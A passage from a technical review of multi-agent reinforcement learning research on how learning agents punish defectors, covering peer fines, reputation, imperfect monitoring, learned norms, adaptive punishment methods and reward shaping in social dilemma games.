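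Punishment also leaves the group as a whole worse off at first. In this example it destroys 20 tokens, while the free riding it is meant to stop destroys only 12 a round, so the group needs two rounds of restored cooperation to make up the loss. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes peer punishment as destroying value twice, because the punisher and the target both lose value that nobody receives.

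Evolutionary models have the same problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) follows the usual set-up, in which a population contains defectors, plain cooperators, and punishers who contribute and also give up a little of their own payoff to fine each defector in their group. A punisher earns less than a plain cooperator in the same group if there are defectors to fine, and the same if there are none. Plain cooperators can therefore gradually replace punishers until defection is profitable again.

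Learning to punish is even harder for an independent learner. Punishing immediately lowers its reward, and it does not account for how punishing will change what the target learns, so it learns to punish less.

One possible remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, 2025) traces this idea, known as a metanorm, to Robert Axelrod. But punishing a non-punisher also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents will want to leave that to others as well, and the problem repeats one level up. *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) notes that agents can limit this problem by contributing to a common punishment fund before they play, because anyone who hasn't contributed is then visible even if nobody has defected. Such a fund is already a step towards a central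 authority. Language-model agents seem to prefer a central authority from the start. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of them discussed what rules to adopt and never proposed costly peer punishment in 30 runs.

### A beam that removes a rival

Punishing can also bring the punisher an immediate private gain. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies twelve agents picking apples in a world much like Harvest. If agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly reduce anyone's reward, but the target loses that harvesting time, and the agent that fires loses the time it spends chasing and aiming.

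The agents were independent value learners, and their behaviour went through three phases.

1. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked apples as they came across them. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. Apples remained plentiful.
2. The agents then became efficient harvesters and began to strip the patches. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when they were acting at random.
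3. From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that they could keep scarce apples for themselves by removing a rival. They came to fire the beam more and more, even when apples were abundant. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

In a comparison run without the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller number of harvesters. At any moment, several agents were out of the game, and the rest could pick freely without exhausting the patches. This explanation does not involve agents learning to punish or deter overharvesting. An agent gains from removing any neighbour, restrained or greedy, since either would have eaten some of the apples.

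This private gain avoids second-order free riding, but it gives agents a reason to use the beam far more than the group needs. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents earned in groups with different numbers of beam users. Late in training, beam users earned more than the others in every mixture, so the only equilibrium was for all agents to use the beam. The group did best when seven agents did not use it.

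The gains were also unequal. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably. It collected more apples than the other eleven, who exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent had the beam and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The inequality disappeared on maps without walls, where regions were harder to defend.

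### Paying the fine to the punisher

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, made the private gain explicit by giving the fine to the agent that imposes it. In each round, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect. At the same time it names the action it wants to fine, which can be cooperation, defection or neither. If its partner takes the named action, the partner pays the agent a fixed fine f:

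reward = game payoff + f (if the agent named what its partner did) − f (if the partner named what the agent did)

An agent loses no reward by fining another, even if it guesses wrong. Because the fine goes from one agent to the other, social welfare depends only on how much the agents cooperate.

Schmid and colleagues let pairs of independent Q-learners fine each other. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator gets −0.5. An agent therefore gains 0.5 by defecting, whether the other cooperates (greed) or defects (fear). Without fines, some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2, the best of the sizes they tried, the agents reached full cooperation after about 500 rounds. Fines also improved results in Chicken, where 2 again worked best.

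However, the rule lets each agent choose which action to fine, and this makes full cooperation less secure. An agent whose partner always cooperates earns nothing by fining defection and 2 a round by fining cooperation. Once both agents always cooperate, each therefore has a reason to start fining cooperation. If both do so, each is better off defecting, and then each gains by fining defection again. For any fine above 0.5, the only equilibrium of a single round has each agent cooperating half the time, so a larger fine would not help. Schmid and colleagues also found that the strategies cycle, with no stable equilibrium. They suggest that their learners may settle on cooperation anyway because the exploration rate falls during training.

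Schmid and colleagues then moved to a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents. If each agent could fine any other for any action, its number of options would grow exponentially with group size, so they paired agents at random in each round and let each fine only its current partner. Cooperation rose above 90 per cent at all three group sizes, whereas without fines it was low and unstable. The fines ranged from 20 to 70 with 32 agents, from 50 to 160 with 64, and from 60 to 300 with 128, and larger fines produced more cooperation. It is hard to tell how severe these fines were, because the published payoff formula caps the total reward of 64 agents at 64 a round, but the plotted totals run into the thousands.

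Some agents kept fining cooperators. The table shows roughly what 64 agents were doing late in training with a fine of 160. The last two columns are calculated from the random pairing and give the average amount each kind of agent would receive and pay in fines per round.

| Behaviour | Agents | Fines received | Fines paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and fines defectors | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Cooperates and fines cooperators | 10 | 150 | 35 |
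| Defects and fines cooperators | 4 | 150 | 125 |

Cooperating is still the better choice, because a defector pays about 90 more in fines than a cooperator. But the agents that enforce cooperation lose about 25 a round through fines, while the cooperators who fine other cooperators gain about 115. These fines don't change the group's total reward, so a high total can hide a steady transfer from the majority to a minority that punishes unjustly. Any one of the 50 could have earned far more by joining that minority, so the behaviour the learners settled on was probably not an equilibrium.

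Letting agents keep the fines they impose does solve the problem of getting them to punish. Schmid and colleagues let only some agents in groups of 16 fine others, and late in training those agents earned more than the rest in every mixture. But when Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, it did worse than plain independent learning in three of four larger games, because agents pursued the reward for punishing and neglected the game itself.

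### Rewarding only just punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi made punishment profitable only when the target had defected. They also tested whether reputation could motivate punishers without payment, as it may among people. Someone who punishes wrongdoers can gain a good reputation, which attracts better partners.

In their main experiments, five agents learned over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated every experiment 20 times. An episode worked as follows.

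1. Each agent received a partner for the episode. In some experiments the pairing was random, and in others each agent chose its partner after seeing everyone's reputation. An agent could not refuse to play with another that had chosen it, so popular agents played more games.
2. In each round, partners played the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1.
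3. Agents then decided whether to punish. Under direct punishment, the two partners judged each other. Under third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair judged one partner each. Some populations used both. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

Each agent was a value learner with separate neural networks for choosing a partner, playing the game and punishing. Reputations were public and always accurate.

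Punishing another agent reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the environment also gave the punisher a bonus of 7 in one version and 12 in the other.

| | Punisher | Target | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

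With the smaller bonus, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended up defecting. With the larger bonus, which gave the punisher 5 more, every population learned to cooperate. Both results held in all six combinations, whether punishment was direct, third-party or both, and reputation and partner choice did not change them.

Reputation may have failed because its benefits are indirect. A punisher loses 3 immediately but attracts better partners only when agents next choose, up to ten rounds later, and only if the others have learned to value punishers. The agents mostly hadn't learned this. Even with the larger bonus, they learned to pick partners who cooperated, but not to prefer punishers over non-punishers in general. In a further test without punishment or partner choice, agents could see reputations and past moves, and all of them again defected.

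The larger bonus worked with both kinds of punishment, but third-party punishment produced more cooperation and direct punishment produced more total reward. The results differed because the two populations learned to tell defectors from cooperators at different times. With the larger bonus, an agent that can't yet tell them apart gains from punishing only if more than five in six of its targets have defected.

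Under direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators often, which discouraged cooperation. Defection stayed high for about 350 episodes. But with so many defectors, agents had many chances to learn which punishments benefited them, and by about episode 265 they were punishing almost only defectors. Cooperation then rose quickly. As defectors became rare, so did punishment, since the agents had learned not to punish cooperators. The remaining defectors therefore faced little pressure to change, and about 10 per cent of the population kept defecting.

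Under third-party punishment, a larger share of the early punishment fell on defectors, so agents learned to cooperate sooner and cooperated more. The agents then had few defectors left to learn from, and some never stopped punishing cooperators. Each such punishment lowered social welfare by 13. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a defection against a cooperator lowers it by only 2, so one unjust punishment would do more harm than six such defections. Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and learned to do so the fastest, but they had twice as many opportunities to punish unjustly and earned the lowest total reward.

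Partner choice made direct punishment somewhat more effective. Without partner choice, cooperation under direct punishment rose and fell in small cycles as agents free-rode, were fined and cooperated again. Partner choice slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment. When agents could see reputations while deciding whom to punish, defection spread under both kinds of punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that agents should punish the target's latest action and disregard its record. The main results held in populations of up to 30 agents.

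These experiments provide good evidence that independent learners will enforce cooperation if they receive a bonus for doing so, and that the promise of a good reputation is a poor substitute. The fine can't fund a bonus of 12, because the defector loses only 3. It could fund the same incentives if punishers lost less by punishing. A punisher that lost nothing by punishing a defector and kept 2 of the 3 that the defector lost would be just as well off as it is with the bonus.

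Even then, someone would have to tell just punishment from unjust punishment. In these experiments the environment did so, without error, by checking whether the target had defected. Dasgupta and Musolesi acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that future agents should develop their own norms. Relying on the environment in this way also weakens the case for having agents punish at all. An environment that can already detect defection could deduct 3 from each defector itself, without giving anyone a bonus and without the risk of unjust punishment. Peer punishment makes more sense where a central authority can check an accusation but can't watch everyone, so agents have information that the authority lacks. Dasgupta and Musolesi have in mind systems such as peer-to-peer networks, in which agents may not agree on a central punisher they all trust. But these agents would also have to agree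 on who certifies that a punishment was just.

### Far-sighted punishers

An agent that looks far enough ahead might punish defectors without being directly rewarded for it, because it would expect to gain from the cooperation that followed. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) describes such a learner, built on a similar principle to LOLA almost a decade earlier. In each round, all the agents play a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and each then decides whether to punish any defectors among the agents it watches. In the simplest arrangement, the agents form a ring and each watches only the next one. Punishing reduces the punisher's reward by 0.1, and the fine is set so that a 20 per cent chance of receiving it makes cooperation the better choice.

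Each agent learns how often to cooperate by ordinary policy gradient, but it learns how often to punish in a different way.

1. It keeps a running estimate of how often the agents it watches cooperate.
2. It compares the estimate with the one from ten rounds earlier and assumes that its own recent choices to punish or not punish caused the change.
3. It projects that change forward for each option, and adjusts its probability of punishing in the direction that promises the most reward.

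't Hoen and colleagues tested what foresight added by removing the projection, so that each agent assumed the others would stay as they were. Groups of four such agents behaved as the theory of second-order free riding predicts. Punishing only reduced an agent's own reward, so the agents learned to stop punishing, and then they all defected. Four far-sighted agents kept cooperating. They started by punishing more than necessary, then cut back to keep more of their reward, until cooperation began to slip and cutting back further would have lost them more reward than it saved. They settled at almost full cooperation, with each agent prepared to punish about half of the defections it saw.

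Groups of up to 20 agents in a ring reached nearly full cooperation. Cooperation declined gradually as group size increased but was still high with 256 agents, the most the computer's memory allowed. When each of the 256 agents watched ten others instead of one, they reached full cooperation, although learning took longer and cooperation dropped further at the start. 't Hoen and colleagues also tried a collective punishment that applied to every agent in the group, including the punisher. This also led to cooperation, and more quickly, but in large groups cooperation first fell almost to zero.

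The ring makes the agents' task easier because only one agent can punish each defector, so nobody can leave the job to someone else. Second-order free riding is a more serious threat when ten agents watch the same defector. Each agent then punished less, but together they still punished enough. Foresight can therefore overcome the problem to some extent, at least where punishers lose little by punishing. 't Hoen and colleagues report that if punishers lose too much and the fine is too small, agents effectively ignore the punishments.

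The method also relies on every agent being far-sighted and responsive, since 't Hoen and colleagues trained each agent only alongside copies of itself. An agent attributes any change it sees in the others to its own punishments, even if something else caused it. If another agent never changes, the method predicts no benefit from punishing it and the punisher learns to stop, so a defector that ignored its fines for long enough would no longer be fined.

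## Recognising defection and scaling the fine to it

A fine deters defection only if it falls mainly on defectors. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, the environment could always detect whether a punished agent had defected. Most monitors would miss some defections and fine some cooperators.

### How errors weaken a fine

Suppose a monitor catches each defection with probability q and wrongly fines each act of cooperation with probability e. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting raises its expected fine from e × f to q × f, so the fine deters it only if

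f × (q − e) > gain from defecting

The table gives the smallest fine that offsets a gain of 1 from defecting, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and the amount an agent that always cooperates would lose under that fine.

| Defections caught (q) | Cooperation wrongly fined (e) | Fine must exceed | Cooperator's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
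| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

Lowering the share of defections caught in the third row by 10 percentage points raises the necessary fine to 3.33, and so does raising the share of cooperators fined by 10 points. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the same equivalence in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. But cooperators lose twice as much in the fifth row, where more of them are fined, as in the fourth.

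In the last row, a cooperator earns 3 a round from mutual cooperation but loses 4 in fines. If the fines are destroyed, both agents would do better with no fines and constant defection, which pays 1 each. With the standard payoffs, this happens whenever e is more than two-thirds of q. If each agent receives the other's fines, the losses cancel out on average.

Experiments with people cast doubt on the theoretical claim that a large enough fine makes up for any amount of missed defection. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game where players could take from others and found that potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction.

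A learning agent may have a similar problem because it forgets. In a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, a fine loses nine-tenths of its effect on the estimated value of defection after 22 unpunished defections. If the monitor catches one defection in 50, the agent will more often than not lose at least that much of a fine's effect before it is fined again.

### Copying what the group punishes

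An agent that doesn't know what counts as defection can look at what other agents punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that do this.

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a punishing beam, every agent receives a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
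2. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image of a situation and estimates the probability that the group would punish.
3. An agent earns a small bonus for firing when its classifier puts that probability at one half or more. It loses twice as much for firing in any other situation, and holding fire earns nothing.
4. After 50 million steps the classifiers stop learning, but the agents continue to adjust their behaviour.

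Only the punishments are public. Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind settings such as roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars from rival companies. The companies may not want to publish their cars' rewards, and people can't publish theirs, but anyone can publicly punish a bad driver by honking.

They tested the agents in two games where agents can free ride and must also choose between several ways of cooperating. In one, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of a colour grow faster the more patches that colour occupies, so the group benefits from settling on one. But half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the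 other, so agents must agree on which kind to clean.

In both games, the classifier groups were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour or one kind of waste. They also earned more in total, even after Vinitsky and colleagues subtracted the losses from punishment. The classifier groups fired the punishment beam about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the Cleanup variant, so the improvement came from how they used the beam rather than from punishing less.

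Detection is much easier in these games than in ordinary Cleanup, because an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the waste it last cleaned, and tends to turn grey after eating. A classifier can therefore spot a likely free-rider from a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs such a visible cue, and suggest that one trained on short video clips could learn other norms.

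A group may also learn a bad norm, because the method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green. Early punishment may not concern defection. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first rule agents learn could be as simple as shooting any agent that might compete with them for a berry in view.

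Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifier, because when it kept learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They offer two possible explanations. Agents might learn to cooperate faster than they learn to stop shooting one another at random, so the classifier would be trained on examples of cooperators being shot and learn to recommend shooting them. Or the classifier might forget how to treat free-riders once free riding became rare. Classifiers trained only on punishments their own agent had witnessed still improved on ordinary learning, but by less.

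### Practice at enforcing rules

Agents also need practice at punishing, which they miss out on when others behave well. Dasgupta and Musolesi's third-party punishers had this problem when their targets learned to cooperate early. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that adding a pointless rule can give agents some of that practice.

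Their agents foraged for berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. The delay made it hard for agents to connect the loss with its cause. The experiment tested whether agents could learn to enforce and obey a rule. It was not a social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it.

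Köster and colleagues compared groups with no rule, groups with a rule against eating the poisonous berry, and groups with a further rule against eating a harmless berry. An agent that broke a rule changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could then punish it with a beam.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken a rule | +15 | 35 | 20 |
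| Has not broken a rule | −20 | 35 | 55 |

With these payoffs, an agent that can't tell rule-breakers from other targets gains from punishing only if more than four in seven targets have broken a rule.

Groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison, but groups with the single rule did, and they eventually earned more in total, even with losses from punishment included. Between about 30 and 50 per cent of the way through training, the groups with the additional, pointless rule earned the most, but there was no clear difference later.

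The agents first stopped punishing the innocent, then became better at punishing rule-breakers, and only then learned to obey. Forbidding a second, harmless berry led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at finding and hitting rule-breakers. This skill is the same whichever rule the target has broken, so the practice also helped agents enforce the rule against the poisonous berry.

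Köster and colleagues checked this by taking agents out of training and placing each alone in a room with a single marked agent. Agents trained with the extra rule were quicker to punish the marked agent. They were also more likely to avoid a poisonous berry when placed with one instead.

These experiments don't explain where the rules or the desire to enforce them come from. Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, marked every violation without error, and gave punishers what they call a "hefty reward". The benefit of the pointless rule probably also depends on how hard punishment is to learn. An agent that punishes by choosing a labelled action in a matrix game would have much less to practise.

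### Predicting which action would hurt most

An agent can't learn a useful norm from a group that doesn't have one. Tang and colleagues proposed Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), in which an agent instead judges others by how much they reduce its own reward.

Each agent trains a network to imagine the worst that another agent could do. The network receives what the agent sees and the actions of everyone except the target, and gives a probability to each action the target could take. Training adjusts these probabilities to maximise

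average of (−the agent's own reward) + β × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and β sets the weight of the entropy term. With this term, the ideal solution makes each action's probability proportional to e^(−reward / β), so more harmful actions get higher probabilities. Without it, the network would put all its probability on the single most harmful action, and a minor harm would get the same zero probability as no harm.

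The agent then checks the target's actual action against these probabilities, and treats it as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a partner's defection lowers the agent's payoff by 3. With β set to 2, defection gets a probability of about 0.82, well above the cutoff of one half. Once trained, the network stays fixed while the agents learn to play.

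The size of the fine depends on the same probabilities:

fine = unit fine × (probability of the action taken / highest probability of any action)

The punisher also loses reward, in the same proportion. Both amounts are destroyed.

To test the grading, Tang and colleagues let agents in a public goods game contribute all, none or a small part of their endowment. Agents that contributed nothing received the full fine, those that contributed a tenth received 79 per cent of the fine, those that contributed a fifth received 70 per cent, and full contributors were not fined. Grading gives a defector some reason to do less harm, which a flat fine would not.

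However, the formula measures harm relative to the worst action then available. Suppose a target has two options, one leaving the agent with 3 and the other with 2.9. With β still at 2, the second gets a probability of 0.51. This is the higher of the two and just over one half, so an action that leaves the agent 0.1 worse off draws the same full fine as one that leaves it 3 worse off. A small error in the network could also trigger the full fine when none of the target's actions do any harm.

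A larger problem is that an action can harm the punisher without being defection. The network leaves out the target's gain and the effect on anyone else. Suppose two agents reach for the same apple, worth 1, and only one can get it. The group's reward is the same whoever gets it, but each agent would do better if the other stood aside, so each would treat the other's attempt as defection. With the fine that Tang and colleagues used in the Coin Game, each would lose 1.1 by punishing and 1.1 by being punished, so the two would lose 4.4 in total.

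The same problem arises in markets, where the action that hurts a seller most is often a rival's price cut. Sellers using this detector would fine one another for competing, which would hurt their customers. The published experiments could not reveal this weakness because, in them, the action that most harmed other agents was also, broadly, the one that harmed the group.

Judging harm to the whole group would be closer to the definition of defection, but each agent would then need to know everyone's rewards, whereas under APC it needs to know only its own. The training objective also counts only the reward received in the same step, so the network might miss free riding in Cleanup, where the harm comes later as waste builds up. The network did handle lasting damage in one of Tang and colleagues' tests, in which picking a forbidden berry permanently reduces the value of other berries.

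### Giving up on fines that don't work

APC agents also punish less often if their fines aren't reducing defection. Each agent divides time into windows of equal length and counts how often the target defected in each. It marks a window as a failure if the target defected at least as often as in the previous window, or about as often as its past average, unless defection was already close to zero. The probability of punishing the next defection is then

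1 − (failed windows / all past windows)

An agent starts by punishing every defection it detects, because the method counts the earliest windows as successes. Against a target that always defects, every later window is a failure, and after ten windows the probability of punishing has fallen to 0.1. The punisher therefore loses much less reward on punishments that don't change the target's behaviour.

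It also means that a defector can wear down its punishers, much as it could with the far-sighted agents of 't Hoen and colleagues. The probability recovers slowly because the formula gives old windows as much weight as recent ones. After nine failures in ten windows, ten successes in a row would raise it only to 0.55.

### The predicted threshold and the measured one

Tang and colleagues worked out how large the unit fine must be in a public goods game with five agents. Each starts a round with 1 unit, the pot triples whatever they contribute, and all five share it equally. An agent gets back 0.6 of each unit it contributes, so it gains 0.4 by withholding. If each of the other four then fines it δ, it loses 4δ. Contributing is the better choice when

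4δ > 0.4, so δ > 0.1

The cost of punishing doesn't appear in this condition because an agent incurs it when others defect, and the amount in a given round is the same whether or not the agent itself contributes. The calculation also assumes that all four agents detect and punish every defection and never fine a contributor.

They then trained agents with fines and punishing costs from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1. With a fine of 0.2, the agents cooperated fully only when the cost of punishing was 0.4 or less. With fines of 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully at every cost tested.

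The low-cost results fit the prediction. A fine of exactly 0.1 leaves an agent indifferent, so 0.2 is the smallest tested fine that should have worked. The failure at higher costs doesn't fit, and Tang and colleagues attribute it to a weak deterrent combined with a cost that hinders learning. The cost of punishing probably makes an agent's reward vary more for reasons unrelated to its own choice, which could hide a small advantage of contributing. Imperfect detection would also raise the threshold. If each agent's q − e were one third, the fine would have to exceed 0.3.

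In the main public goods experiment, the fine and the punishing cost are both 0.7, seven times the predicted threshold. For each defection, the defector loses 2.8 and its four punishers lose another 2.8 between them, on top of the 2 that the group loses from the missing contribution. The agents can bear such heavy fines only if defection soon becomes rare.

### Tests in larger games

Tang and colleagues next tested APC in four grid worlds. They chose the fine for each world by hand to offset the likely gain from defecting, and again set the punisher's cost equal to the fine.

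| Game | Agents | How an agent cooperates | How an agent defects | Unit fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Leaves the partner's coins alone | Takes one, gaining 1 while the partner loses 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clears a snow pile, giving everyone 6 at a cost of 4 to itself | Waits for someone else to clear it | 2.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | Joins at least one other in hunting a stag for a shared 10 | Hunts a hare alone for 1 | 0.4 |
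| Foraging | 12 | Picks ordinary berries worth 3 | Picks a forbidden berry worth 4, which permanently reduces ordinary berries to 1 | 0.7 |

They compared APC with seven other methods. In four of these, agents could choose a punishing action. The four were plain independent policy-gradient learners, LOLA, D3C (in which agents learn to mix their rewards to make the group more efficient), and a method that rewards agents for influencing one another. In the fifth, a separate network trained to raise the group's reward decided whom to punish. The last two, Schmid and colleagues' method and the classifier method, rewarded agents for punishing.

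APC agents learned to cooperate in all four games and earned the most in every one. D3C came closest, succeeding more slowly in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game. But its agents often failed to hunt stags together, and they did worse than plain learners in Foraging. LOLA agents learned to clear the snow, though more slowly than APC agents, and only partly learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Only APC stopped agents from picking the forbidden berries.

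The scores count only rewards from the games and leave out fines and the reward agents lose by punishing, so they overstate how well APC agents did early in training, when they were still punishing frequently. The omission matters less once defection is rare. Vinitsky et al. and Köster et al. both included losses from punishment in their totals.

To find out which parts of APC mattered, Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a random network and, separately, fixed the probability of punishing at 1. The table gives the group's total reward, averaged over five training runs.

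| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Random detector | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
| Every detected defection punished | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

The benefit disappeared without the trained detector. If a detector is as likely to flag cooperation as defection (q = e), no fine is large enough to deter defection.

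The adaptive probability contributed almost nothing to cooperation in these tests, and fixing it changed the totals by less than 0.2 per cent. Every agent used the same method and responded to fines, so defection soon fell and there were few failed punishments to avoid. The adaptive probability did make a difference when Tang and colleagues paired an APC agent with one that always defected. The APC agent gradually stopped punishing, while the version with a fixed probability kept giving up reward to punish a partner that would never change.

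They also paired APC agents with ordinary learners in the public goods game and Stag Hunt. The ordinary learners began to cooperate, so the APC agents punished them less. This is evidence that the fines work on agents that don't use APC, though it comes from only two fairly simple games.

### Agents that collect rewards for punishing

The two methods that rewarded agents for punishing did badly in these tests. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than plain learners in three games: the snowdrift game, Stag Hunt and Foraging.

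The classifier method failed most severely in the Coin Game, where both agents ended up punishing every action. They collected the bonuses for punishing and never learned to pick up coins. This can happen because each classifier learns from punishments that the agents themselves hand out. Once both agents punish most actions, both classifiers predict punishment for every action, so every punishment earns the bonus and none incurs the deduction for punishing against the norm.

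Vinitsky and colleagues had better results with sixteen agents whose colours showed what they had been doing. In the Coin Game, the norm comes from only two agents, so there are no others whose restraint could offset an early habit of punishing too much. It is also unclear how closely the tested version followed the original. Tang and colleagues credit the method to Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, but the name they use and the bonus for punishing come from Vinitsky and colleagues.

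Köster and colleagues also rewarded agents for punishing and did not see this spiral. Their environment determined who had broken a rule, regardless of what the agents were punishing, and an agent that punished the innocent received a penalty of 20. A bonus seems much safer when the agents receiving it can't influence the judgement it depends on.

### Punishing by rule

APC avoids such bonuses because its agents don't choose whether to punish. When the detector flags an action, the agent punishes it with the probability given by the formula, even though this lowers its own reward. Agents learn only how to play the game, not whether to punish, so second-order free riding can't arise.

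Yaman and colleagues make the same assumption more openly. In their model, each agent repeatedly picks a role, such as farmer or soldier, and a shared table specifies how much an agent in one role must reward or fine an agent in another. A search process makes random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, minus a small deduction for each rule. The resulting rules transfer rewards to agents that take on necessary roles with low payoffs. Yaman and colleagues state that participation is "not voluntary", and justify this by supposing a further norm that requires everyone to apply the table. They also point out that compulsory sanctions can lead a group to learn any behaviour, useful or not.

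Tang and colleagues' comparison therefore gave APC an advantage over most of its rivals. Plain learners and LOLA agents, for example, had to discover that punishing could benefit them, and generally didn't. APC probably succeeded partly because its decision to punish was built in.

A fairer test would let each agent turn off its punishing rule. In the public goods game with a fine of 0.7, an agent gains only 0.4 by defecting, so one punisher is enough to deter it. The other agents could stop punishing, save 0.7 for each defection they ignored, and still benefit from the cooperation the remaining punisher sustained.

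## Building the penalty into an agent's own reward

If each agent's own reward makes defection unattractive, agents do not need to punish one another. A designer can arrange this through reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward an agent trains on. These terms usually exist only in training. They change what the agent learns to do, but its owner still receives only the game's own payoff.

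Some kinds of shaping help an agent learn faster but leave defection as profitable as before. Others change which action is best.

### Shaping that leaves the game unchanged

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state of the world a number, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. At every step the agent receives

extra reward = discount × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

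Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the designer gives a potential of 10 to every state in which the agent has just cooperated and 0 to all others. The first time the agent cooperates, it receives a bonus of 9, but later losses cancel this bonus whether it then defects or keeps cooperating. If it defects, it loses 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the time it first cooperated. If it keeps cooperating, it loses 1 in every later step, and those losses are also worth 9 in total at that time.

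The same cancellation happens with any potentials. The agent gains each state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent can't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to games. Potential-based shaping changes an agent's total reward by the same amount under every policy it could choose, so the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that for any other form of added reward, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. *ARMS* (2026),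 which describes an automatic shaping method, proves that in deterministic worlds shaping preserves the equilibria if the new rewards rank outcomes in the same order as the old ones.

Potential-based shaping therefore can't remove a social dilemma, but it can change what agents learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped value learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose starting estimates have each state's potential added to them. If a game has several equilibria, those starting estimates can determine which one the agents reach.

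Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with two Q-learners. The first agent chose between a safe state with a reward of 9 and a risky one. In the risky state, the agents received 10 if they then picked the same action and lost 10 if they didn't. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate on the 10 in 72 per cent of cases. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to 100 per cent. Potentials that favoured a mismatch reduced it to zero, but the agents settled on the safe 9 instead of mismatching, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when Devlin and Kudenko replaced the potentials with an ordinary bonus of 30 for mismatching.

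This kind of shaping is useful where cooperation is already an equilibrium, as in Stag Hunt or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment in which an agent with shaping led one without it to behaviour that gave the pair a higher average reward. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so shaping can't lead agents to one.

### Giving weight to a partner's reward

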